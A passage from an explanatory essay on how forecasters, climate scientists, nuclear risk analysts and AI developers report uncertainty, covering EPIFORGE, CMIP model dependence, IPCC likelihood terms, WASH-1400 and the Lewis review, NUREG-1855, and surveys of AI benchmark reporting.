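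The single models' 95% intervals for deaths still had a median coverage of only 42%, compared with 78% for the combined projection. Some of the selected scenarios may have differed from reality in ways nobody could check, such as how strictly people followed restrictions. But coverage more than 50 percentage points below the intended 95% suggests that many modellers were overconfident even about what would happen if their assumptions held.

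### What the EPIFORGE guideline asks for

Medical journals have long used checklists for reporting clinical trials, but epidemic forecasters had none. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) introduced EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist of 19 items. A panel of 46 modellers and users of forecasts helped rate the proposed items for importance.

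Three of the items from Pollett and colleagues deal directly with uncertainty. Forecasters should present and explain the uncertainty in their results, ideally in the abstract and discussion too. They should also explain it in nontechnical terms and describe the forecast's weaknesses, including problems with the data and methods. Pollett and colleagues accept a description of the uncertainty in words, without numbers. Other items ask forecasters to document their assumptions and explain how they checked the model's accuracy.

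Pollett and colleagues wrote the checklist for forecasts, but they think much of it may also be useful for scenario projections. By the checklist's standard, Report 9 described its assumptions and general weaknesses well but did poorly at explaining how uncertain the projected deaths were.

Most of these items, like the recommendations of Simmonds and colleagues, don't test whether an interval is wide enough. The request to compare results with a simple benchmark, where possible, is harder to satisfy with a bad model. If the teams in the US forecast hub had compared coverage, most would have had to report that a forecast of no change gave more reliable 95% intervals than their own model.

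## Climate projections: comparing models of different structure

CovidSim did not include care homes, and no choice of parameters could have added them. Researchers need to compare differently built models to find out how much a result depends on a model's structure, and climate scientists have more models to compare than researchers in almost any other field. Since 1995, research groups around the world have run the same experiments on their own models for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). In one experiment, every group simulates this century with the same greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists call the collected results a multi-model ensemble and often report the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

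The sixth round, CMIP6, has more than 60 named models (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2022, *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS) for regional applications*). Any group with the computers and the interest can take part, and nobody chose the models to cover the range of plausible structures. Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity".

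### Where the spread comes from

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divides the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. Internal variability is the climate's natural fluctuation, which can hide a warming trend for a decade or so. Model uncertainty is the disagreement between models given the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing how much people will emit.

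They took 15 models from an earlier round of CMIP, each run with low, medium and high emissions, and drew a smooth curve through each of the 45 projections. The wiggles around the curves gave the internal variability. The differences between curves for the same scenario gave the model uncertainty, and the differences between the three scenarios' averages gave the scenario uncertainty. If the three parts don't affect one another, their variances add up:

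total variance = V + M(t) + S(t)

V is internal variability, M is model uncertainty, S is scenario uncertainty and t is the number of years ahead. Suppose two models project 2 and 3 degrees of warming with low emissions, and 4 and 5 degrees with high emissions. The variance within each scenario is 0.25, which is M. The scenario averages are 2.5 and 4.5 degrees, and their variance is 1, which is S. Ignoring V, the total variance is 1.25, and the choice of emissions scenario accounts for 80% of it.

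Hawkins and Sutton treated V as constant, while M and S grow with time. The largest source of uncertainty therefore depends on how far ahead someone looks:

| Decade ahead | Largest source of uncertainty in regional temperature |
|---|---|
| First | Internal variability, with 40–60% of the total in most regions |
| Fourth | Model uncertainty almost everywhere, with over 70% at high latitudes |
| Ninth | Scenario uncertainty in much of the world, but model uncertainty at high latitudes |

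Each source's share of the uncertainty also depends on the quantity being projected. For rainfall, internal variability is the dominant source everywhere in the first decade, and in many regions it remains so until the third (Hawkins and Sutton, 2011, *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*).

This division helps researchers decide what to study. Better models could improve a temperature projection 40 years ahead, but they can't predict what governments will do about emissions. The exact shares are less certain. A fourth scenario with extreme emissions would have raised S, just as wider parameter ranges would have changed the shares in CovidSim. Hawkins and Sutton also think each of their three estimates is probably a lower limit. They measured how much the models differ from one another, which need not match how far the models are from the truth.

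### The range of climate sensitivity

Climate models disagree widely about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level and stayed there. *Range Dynamics of Striped Field Mouse (Apodemus agrarius) in Northern Eurasia*, an ecology paper that uses climate projections, reports a range of 1.83°C to 5.67°C across the CMIP6 models.

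Most of this spread comes from clouds, especially low ones. Warming changes how much sunlight clouds reflect, which adds to the warming or reduces it. Low clouds are smaller than the grid cells of a global simulation, so each modeling group has to represent them with simplified formulas. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) report in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* that decades of development have not made the models' results converge systematically, and that the spread is larger in CMIP6 than in the previous round, CMIP5. Some of the high-sensitivity models became more sensitive after their developers made certain clouds more realistic.

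### Models that share code

The main objection to using the spread as a measure of uncertainty is that the models are not independent. Research groups read the same papers, test against the same observations and borrow one another's code. If all of them borrow a formula that makes the planet warm too much, their results will agree, and the spread will not reflect the error.

Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, worked out how much wider the uncertainty should be. They assumed that the models' projections are draws from the distribution of possible future temperatures, and that every pair of models has the same correlation r. The best estimate of the variance of that distribution is then

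σ² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n(1 − r))

where xᵢ is the projection of model i, x̄ is the average projection and n is the number of models. If r is 0, this is the ordinary variance of the projections. If r is 0.5, the variance doubles and the range becomes about 1.4 times as wide. At 0.75 the range doubles, and at 0.99 it is ten times as wide.

Jewson and Hawkins thought r could be as high as 0.99 but considered it effectively impossible to estimate at the time. Estimating it would require tuning models only on data up to some past year, then comparing their forecasts with what happened next. For forecasts 15 years ahead, they could find only four such tests in the record up to 2010.

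Kuma (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, later traced the code ancestry of 167 models and found 12 main families. The three largest make up about 70% of CMIP6, compared with 52% of CMIP5, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024). When Kuma's team gave less weight to each model from a large family, the average sensitivity in CMIP6 fell by about 0.25°C. Merrifield and colleagues instead grouped models by the similarity of their simulated climates, and counting each family once lowered the median by 0.43°C. Shared code had therefore affected the middle of the range as well as its width.

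But models that share code don't always give similar results. The two largest families in CMIP6, with 17 and 14 models, each cover a wide range of climate sensitivities, because groups that share a component still set its parameters differently. Shared code is therefore only a rough guide to how much independent evidence the models provide. Agreement between models isn't always a sign of dependence either. As Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, good models should agree wherever observations settle how a process works.

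AI evaluators face a similar problem. If three teams test an AI model on the same tasks with the same scoring program, they may well get the same score even if the tasks or the program are flawed.

### Attempts to correct for dependence

Some researchers respond by weighting models by family, and others by how well the models reproduce the observed climate. Both approaches can go wrong, so Abramowitz and colleagues want researchers to test any weights on data they didn't use to choose them. Researchers can't yet observe the climate of 2080, so one method is to treat one model as if it were the real world. They use its simulated past to choose weights for the other models, then check whether the weighted projection predicts its simulated future better than a plain average does. They repeat this with each model in turn.

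In one test of this kind, a group of models selected for matching past average temperatures also did well in the simulated future, but a group selected for matching the past temperature trend did not, even though the trend might seem more relevant. Passing the test does not guarantee accurate projections, because models that share a bias will predict one another better than they predict the real climate.

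*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes accounting for shared bias by splitting each model's error into a part common to all the models and a part unique to that model. Comparing models reveals only the unique part. Researchers need observations to learn about the common part, and they must assume the error will be similar in a warmer climate.

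A more radical proposal is to stop combining the projections. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio propose that governments treat every credible model as possibly correct and choose a policy with all of them in mind. This removes the need to weight the models, but someone still has to decide which ones are credible, and the true climate may lie outside the range of all their projections.

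### How the IPCC arrived at a narrower range

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, did not use the models' own sensitivities to set the range for climate sensitivity in its Sixth Assessment Report. The chapter by Forster and colleagues gave a best estimate of 3°C, a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. The IPCC defines these terms as probabilities of at least 66% and 90%. The likely range in the Fifth Assessment was twice as wide, from 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

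The models fit these ranges poorly. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2021) plotted 50 CMIP6 models, of which 23 were in the likely range and 40 in the very likely range. Eight were above 5°C and two were below 2°C. A fair sample of 50 from the IPCC's distribution would have had about 33 in the likely range and 45 in the very likely range.

Forster and colleagues relied on four kinds of evidence instead:

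| Evidence | Central estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes, such as the response of clouds | 3.4°C | 2.1–7.7°C |
| Warming measured since the 19th century | 2.5–3.5°C | Above 1.8°C |
| Climates of the distant past | 3.3–3.4°C | Above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | 1.5–5°C |
| All four together | 3°C | 2–5°C |

An emergent constraint is a relationship that holds across many models, for example between a model's climate sensitivity and how much warming it simulates for recent decades. Scientists use the observed warming to judge which sensitivities are plausible.

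The combined range can be narrower than any of the four separate ranges because the evidence accumulates. If two kinds of evidence each make a sensitivity below 2°C improbable, it is even less probable given both. And if measured warming does not rule out a sensitivity of 7°C but another kind of evidence does, 7°C is improbable.

One reason for leaving out the raw spread was to avoid double counting, since scientists had already used the models to work out the four kinds of evidence. Forster and colleagues also thought the models' shared code made the spread hard to interpret. Developers sometimes retune or discard a model with odd results before anyone else sees it, so the published models may be more alike than the full set they built.

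They also compared the models with observations. Models with a sensitivity above 5°C generally warmed more after the 1970s than the real world did, and the few of them that simulated ancient climates didn't match the observed temperatures. But models with high and low sensitivity could both match the record over the whole period since the 19th century. Too much cooling from air pollution can offset a high sensitivity, so a good fit to the past doesn't show that a model represents either one correctly.

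The upper limit of 5°C is the weakest part of the range. Forster and colleagues did not widen the combined range for unknown errors because they thought it unlikely that all the evidence was biased in the same way. But all four kinds of evidence rely to some extent on climate models, so a defect shared by the models could affect more than one. The limits also depend on how the evidence is judged. An earlier assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, cited by the Australian research centre CLEX (2021), gave a very likely range of 2.3°C to 4.7°C, which widened to between 2.0°C and 5.7°C when it had to hold under alternative judgements. The IPCC had only medium confidence in the 5°C limit and kept the most sensitive models to show what an unlikely but very damaging future might look like.

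Up to the Fifth Assessment, the models' climate sensitivities were too close together to cover the IPCC's very likely range. In the Sixth, they extended beyond it. It was therefore reasonable to object that shared code makes the spread too narrow, but no fixed correction, such as doubling the width, would have worked for both generations of models.

### "Likely" and "high confidence"

IPCC authors express uncertainty with two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The likelihood scale gives fixed meanings to seven phrases, as listed by Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net:

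| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. The level depends on how much evidence there is, how good and consistent it is, and how far experts agree. A person can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An AI developer could likewise write that serious misuse is very unlikely, but that it has low confidence in this estimate because the only evidence is one small trial.

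In practice the scales are harder to keep apart. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that IPCC authors had applied them inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remained unclear. Dethier's *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023) shows that some of the probabilities rest on how often a statistical procedure would succeed and others on degrees of belief, and concludes that neither meaning fits them all. Forster and colleagues used expert judgement to set the limits of the likely range for sensitivity about halfway between the best estimate and the limits of the very likely range, so the 66% attached to that range is not the output of an exact calculation.

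Researchers asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the IPCC's phrases conveyed. According to Fordham Now, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%, when the IPCC means more than 90%. People tended to read every phrase as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Interpretations also vary widely between people. Juanchich (2020) cites research in which some people took "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance.

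Printing numbers beside the IPCC's probability terms raised the share of interpretations that matched its definitions from 27% to only 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The wording can also affect trust. In a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents, some IPCC phrases made people think that scientists were divided or that a prediction was implausible, according to *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025).

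An AI developer who calls a risk "unlikely" without giving a number can expect at least as much confusion, because readers have no official table defining the word. The IPCC could improve its own wording in the Seventh Assessment, which it is now preparing. It scheduled expert review of the first draft on physical science for 10 August to 2 October 2026.

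## Nuclear risk assessment: what the analysis does not contain

If every climate model in an ensemble leaves out the same process, comparing the models will not reveal the omission. Nuclear engineers call the uncertainty from events or pathways that an analysis does not contain "completeness uncertainty". Their work is the closest precedent for a developer's claim that an AI model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because they had to estimate the frequency of an accident that had never happened.

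In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. By then, American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for at most about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and no core had melted. Rasmussen's team published its results in 1975 as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400.

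### From a broken pipe to a melted core

The team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system can work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Its branches meet at "and" gates, where several things must all fail, or at "or" gates, where one failure is enough.

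Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core. Each pump fails 1% of the time. The core melts only if both pumps fail, so the fault tree joins the two failures with an "and" gate, and the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Multiplying this by the frequency of pipe breaks gives one core melt in 10 million reactor-years.

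Rasmussen's team did this for thousands of possible accidents, using records of how often pumps, valves and people fail. It added up the important ones and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The team then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with different weather and population patterns. It concluded that 100 reactors had a one in a million chance per year of an accident killing 1,000 people or more, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many in an American city.

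The team estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, so the core-melt figure could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. It admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought a missing one was unlikely to change the overall risk much.

### Two pumps that fail together

Multiplying the two pumps' probabilities assumes that they fail independently. But the same flood could stop both, or the same mechanic could reassemble both wrongly. If p is the probability that one pump fails and c is the share of failures with a common cause, then

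P(both fail) = cp + ((1 − c)p)²

With p at 0.01 and c at 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is roughly eleven times the original figure, although each pump is as reliable as before. An analyst who still assumed independence would have to raise each pump's failure probability from 1% to 3.3% to get the same answer.

With common causes included, a third pump lowers the probability of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. If the pumps failed independently, it would make the system 100 times safer. A developer with two filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests has the same problem, since a cleverly worded request that gets past one may well get past the other.

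In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several redundant safety systems. The plant had violated rules for keeping the cables of such systems apart. Staff kept the core covered with water partly by using a pump meant for another purpose. WASH-1400, published that October, did not identify fire as an important cause of accidents.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the Commission appointed seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain the error bounds were "greatly understated".

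One of their examples concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when operators insert them. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and put the probability for a single rod at 10⁻⁴. If rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures affect all the rods, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper limits and took their geometric mean:

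√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," and they would have preferred a pair of reasonable limits to a single number. They thought the team's habit of fitting the same type of curve to all its failure data would cause much smaller errors, of a factor of two, or three at most.

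The team also failed to carry some uncertainties through to its final estimates, including the one about control rods. It studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the error bounds. Lewis and colleagues concluded that error bounds of a factor of five were too narrow, but had no time to work out a better figure.

Some errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team gave little credit to operators who improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews by the power industry's research institute, defends the study on this point. It estimates that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high, and that its error bars were 13 times too small. Critics and defenders disagreed about the risk, but both thought the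 team had been overconfident.

The reviewers were less certain that the analysis was complete. No major new accident sequence had turned up since 1975, but some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" about whether one would. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that any such analysis could show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. That limit was weak, because 300 reactor-years without a melt can rule out, at the 95% level, only rates above about one melt per 100 reactor-years, 200 times the team's estimate.

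Lewis and colleagues criticised the executive summary most harshly, the part that most politicians and members of the public read. It compared reactors favourably with car crashes and hurricanes, but the comparison counted only early deaths, not later cancers. The factor of five appeared in notes under the graphs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now says in its history of the study that the summary presented the low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

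### What the Commission withdrew

In January 1979 the Commission's chairman sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. It did not reject the whole study, and staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accidents, but not to estimate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would get the Lewis review with it.

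Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open after the reactor had shut down, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as major contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were paying too little attention to these problems. The event trees were therefore more useful for identifying what needed fixing than for estimating how often a core would melt.

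The accident is only weak evidence against the estimated frequency. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 300 reactor-years is about 1.5%, and at the upper error bound it is about 7%. Little radioactivity escaped, which fits the team's view that a typical core melt would probably kill nobody.

### Three types of uncertainty under NUREG-1855

American plant owners now use such analyses when they ask the Commission for permission to change a reactor or its operating rules. The Commission's guidance on uncertainty, known as NUREG-1855, dates from 2009. The 2017 revision was still the latest version listed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in August 2026. In it, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, separate three types of uncertainty that come from a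 lack of knowledge:

| Type | Example | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How often a pump fails | Give the number a probability distribution and propagate it to the result |
| Model | How a pump's seals behave without cooling | Test credible alternatives and see whether the decision changes |
| Completeness, known gap | No analysis of earthquakes | Add the missing risk, show that it is too small to matter, or narrow the request |
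| Completeness, unknown gap | An accident nobody has thought of | Rely on safety margins and monitoring |

In Simmonds and colleagues' terms, model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty are both about structure. Separating them is still useful because an analyst can vary an assumption in the model but not one the model leaves out.

When propagating parameter uncertainty, multiplying average failure probabilities can understate the risk if components share the same uncertain failure rate. Suppose engineers think a type of pump is equally likely to fail 0.2% or 1.8% of the time, for an average of 1%. If both backup pumps are of this type, they have the same failure rate, whichever it is. The average probability that both fail is (0.002² + 0.018²)/2, or 0.000164, which is 64% higher than the 0.0001 from multiplying the averages. Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to check whether this effect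 matters before they compare the result with the Commission's acceptance guidelines, which work much like the thresholds in AI safety policies.

Model uncertainty can have a far larger effect. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, analysts don't know whether a plant needs one or both of its two pumps in a particular accident. If it needs only one, the system fails only when both pumps fail, which has a probability of 0.0001. If it needs both, the system fails when either pump fails, and the probability rises to about 0.02. An analyst can save a lot of work by adopting a consensus model, which experts have reviewed and widely accepted, instead of testing alternatives, but the experts can be wrong.

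An analyst can often address a known gap with a bounding analysis, which replaces a realistic estimate with the worst credible case. If the analysis leaves out fires in a room, the analyst can assume that every fire there destroys all the equipment and that nobody puts it out. If the added risk is still tiny, a detailed analysis is unnecessary. One suggested criterion for fires is a core-damage frequency below one in 10 million per year, and the rooms excluded this way should together make up less than 5% of the plant's fire risk. The analyst must document the reasons for every exclusion.

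Analysts have no convincing way to bound some known gaps. According to Drouin and colleagues, they typically leave out the effects of ageing and of how well an organisation is run, because there is no agreed way to include them. Lewis and colleagues had already recommended that in such cases analysts state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to quantify what they cannot. Nobody can describe or bound the unknown gaps, so engineers can only build a plant with more protection than the analysis seems to require and keep watching for surprises.

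### Predicted and observed accidents

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared predicted rates of core-damage accidents with the world's accident record. For most existing light-water reactors, the most common type, analysts predicted between one accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one in 100,000. The world had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the highest prediction implied about one accident. There had been three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The total is five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately.

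Sornette and colleagues warn that such small numbers are unreliable. If the true expectation is one accident, three or more will occur by luck about 8% of the time. The light-water estimates also did not apply to Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design. Excluding it leaves two accidents, and two or more would occur by luck about a quarter of the time. The record is much harder to reconcile with the lower prediction of one in 100,000, which would give only about a 0.5% chance of two or more accidents.

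Defenders of the method can also reply that each estimate is for one reactor with a good safety culture, not for all reactors worldwide. That is true, but analysts usually treated each reactor separately, so most estimates left out events that disable several at once, as the tsunami at Fukushima did.

To get more data, Sornette and colleagues turned to a list of 99 incidents at nuclear facilities that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The losses followed a power law:

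P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^0.7

Under this formula, losses at least ten times as large are only about five times rarer. Sornette and colleagues concluded that losses above $1 billion were about 100 times more frequent than older risk studies had estimated. The incident rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, but the proportion of incidents that became very expensive did not clearly change.

The factor of 100 is probably too high. The list covers many kinds of facility, and its losses include lost production. The predicted curve goes back to WASH-1400, in which Rasmussen's team counted the cost of evacuation and clean-up but not damage to the plant or the cost of replacing its electricity. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in the facilities and losses counted.

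Another way to get more data is to count near misses. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Commission searched 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 events that could have led to serious core damage, 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. But someone still has to judge how close each event came to a disaster. As Lewis and colleagues point out, hundreds of cars a day pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street, but the distance alone doesn't show how often they will crash.

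## What AI model reports include and omit

Reviewers could criticise the control-rod estimate in WASH-1400 because Rasmussen's team had shown how they calculated it. Outsiders checking an AI developer's claim usually have to start from the model report, and they can't recalculate what the developer left out.

Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 show what developers and evaluators tend to publish. Most of the findings fit into one of the four categories that Simmonds and colleagues used for seven scientific fields (response, input, parameters and structure), though the surveys don't use these categories themselves.

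### What the surveys checked

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmarks (sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) that test whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include whether the developer states the number of questions, the exact version of the AI model and the uncertainty of the score.

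*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which left 23 to check. Sixteen of these were each met at least partly by one or more developers for some test, and eight of the 16 were met fully. No developer met the other seven even partly.

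The figure of 16 is the score of a hypothetical report that matches the best of the three companies on every criterion. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests, so the industry as a whole was probably worse.

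Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) read 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 for *Audit Cards*, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items, including assumptions, limitations and the testers' access. The average score was 0.86.

For *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 AI models and 635 benchmarks, and used software to check which details accompanied each score.

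*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine reviewers recorded how each benchmark's developers defined, sampled and scored what they wanted to measure.

Most of this work measures documentation rather than uncertainty. Staufer and colleagues would give a report full marks for review if its writers stated that nobody had reviewed it and justified the lack of review. Publishing a test's settings does not show how much the score would change under other settings, but nobody else can find that out if the developer keeps the settings private.

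| Source of uncertainty | In a benchmark result | What the surveys found |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Whether an answer counts as correct | 96.5% of entries in the database lacked a basic test setting |
| Input | Human scores used for comparison | 32.4% of benchmark papers included a human baseline |
| Parameters | The average score, and the gap between two AI models | 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
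| Structure | The step from a score to an ability, and from there to a risk | None of three model reports stated what evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Only the 16.0% is directly about whether researchers quantified uncertainty.

### Settings, answer formats and scoring

None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined fully described how testers elicited the model's capabilities, including the prompts, tools and computing budget. Readers therefore can't rule out weak elicitation, which makes an AI model look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its o3 report, calling evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

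Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold such details, which could help attackers or competitors. For sensitive cases, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report.

Even a small choice about a test's format can change the conclusion. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the research organisation SecureBio, measures how well AI models find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, in which a model must select every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

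The easier version had probably obscured real progress, perhaps because both models scored close to its maximum. An interval around the 59% would not have revealed this. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. The two versions also had slightly different questions. For another test in the same report, OpenAI clearly stated that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

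Reuel and colleagues checked their database for two basic settings, the temperature (how random the AI model's choice of words is) and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of AI agents, they also looked for details such as the agent's plan and limits. Of the 50,461 combinations of AI model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. All the entries for agents lacked the plan and the limits.

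For 180 pairs of AI model and benchmark, the database held results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published the settings in a document that the software did not read, since the team took its data from leaderboards, shared databases and direct contributions. Even so, the settings rarely appeared alongside the score, which is a problem for anyone who sees the score on a leaderboard.

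Sometimes it isn't clear which test a score belongs to. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on "MATH". They traced the number to the accuracy on one category of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family.

Scoring rules cause errors too. According to Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with the expected answer, and 21.1% required a specific output format that can itself be difficult to produce. An AI model may produce the correct answer and still fail because of a misplaced bracket. Another 17.1% used a language model to judge at least some answers, which is more flexible, but the judge can be wrong. The STREAM criteria therefore include whether the developer compared an automatic grader with human graders or other automatic ones.

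### When two organisations test the same AI model

Repeating a test independently can reveal such errors, but the results of independent repeats are rarely published. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of AI model and benchmark they collected.

When they could compare results, they flagged any difference above 5%. Of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported a result on the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had a difference above 5%. Among the surveys' findings, this comes closest to measuring the size of the uncertainty, because it shows how much a score can change when someone else runs the test.

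However, the 181 groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the database, so we can't conclude from them that half of all published scores are wrong by more than 5%. Among all pairs of AI model and benchmark with results from more than one party, only 7.2% exceed the threshold.

The threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and an AI model has a 50% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly but always gets the same result on the other 60. Two organisations that test it in the same way will get scores more than five points apart about 22% of the time. Reuel and colleagues would need to know the number of questions and repeated runs to separate such differences from those caused by settings.

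Independent testing also varies by subject. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general benchmarks, but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure is encouraging, but it comes from a database of public results, so it is weak evidence about private tests for dangerous capabilities, which outsiders usually cannot repeat.

### Human scores for comparison

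A score of 60% on a virology test means little unless readers know how virologists score on it. Any conclusion then depends on the human score, which has uncertainties of its own. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers could see only that it had improved on its predecessors.

Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three it was plausibly within the margin of error. This comparison gives a different impression of the risk than "somewhat better than the last version" does, although Google's own numbers are the same.

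The added scores also have a weakness, which Reed and colleagues disclose. The human experts took the harder version of the virology test, which required them to find all the correct choices, while Gemini took the easier one, so the comparison makes Gemini look better against the experts than it should.

Under the STREAM standard, developers should describe how they recruited the people in a human baseline, how they got the best performance out of them, and how the human test differed from the AI test. According to McCaslin and colleagues, claims that a model is "above human average" can appear without a clear definition of how expert the humans were. The model could have beaten the average student, the average biologist or the average virologist, and only the last result would be much evidence that it could replace a virologist.

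### Error bars

All three model reports included some version of the virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, so readers could tell what its error bars stood for. Google's report was otherwise the least complete of the three by the STREAM criteria, and it lacked the human scores that the other two included.

Academic papers on benchmarks also rarely report uncertainty. Only 16.0% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the seven-field audit, ecology had the lowest rate of reporting parameter uncertainty, at about 60% of papers. The two surveys measured somewhat different things, so the exact size of the gap means little, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

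Two reviewers read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement across all the questions was about halfway between chance and perfect. It is probably easier to judge whether a paper contains a statistical test than to answer most of the other questions, such as whether a definition is contested. A more important limit is that the latest papers are from 2024, so practice may have improved since.

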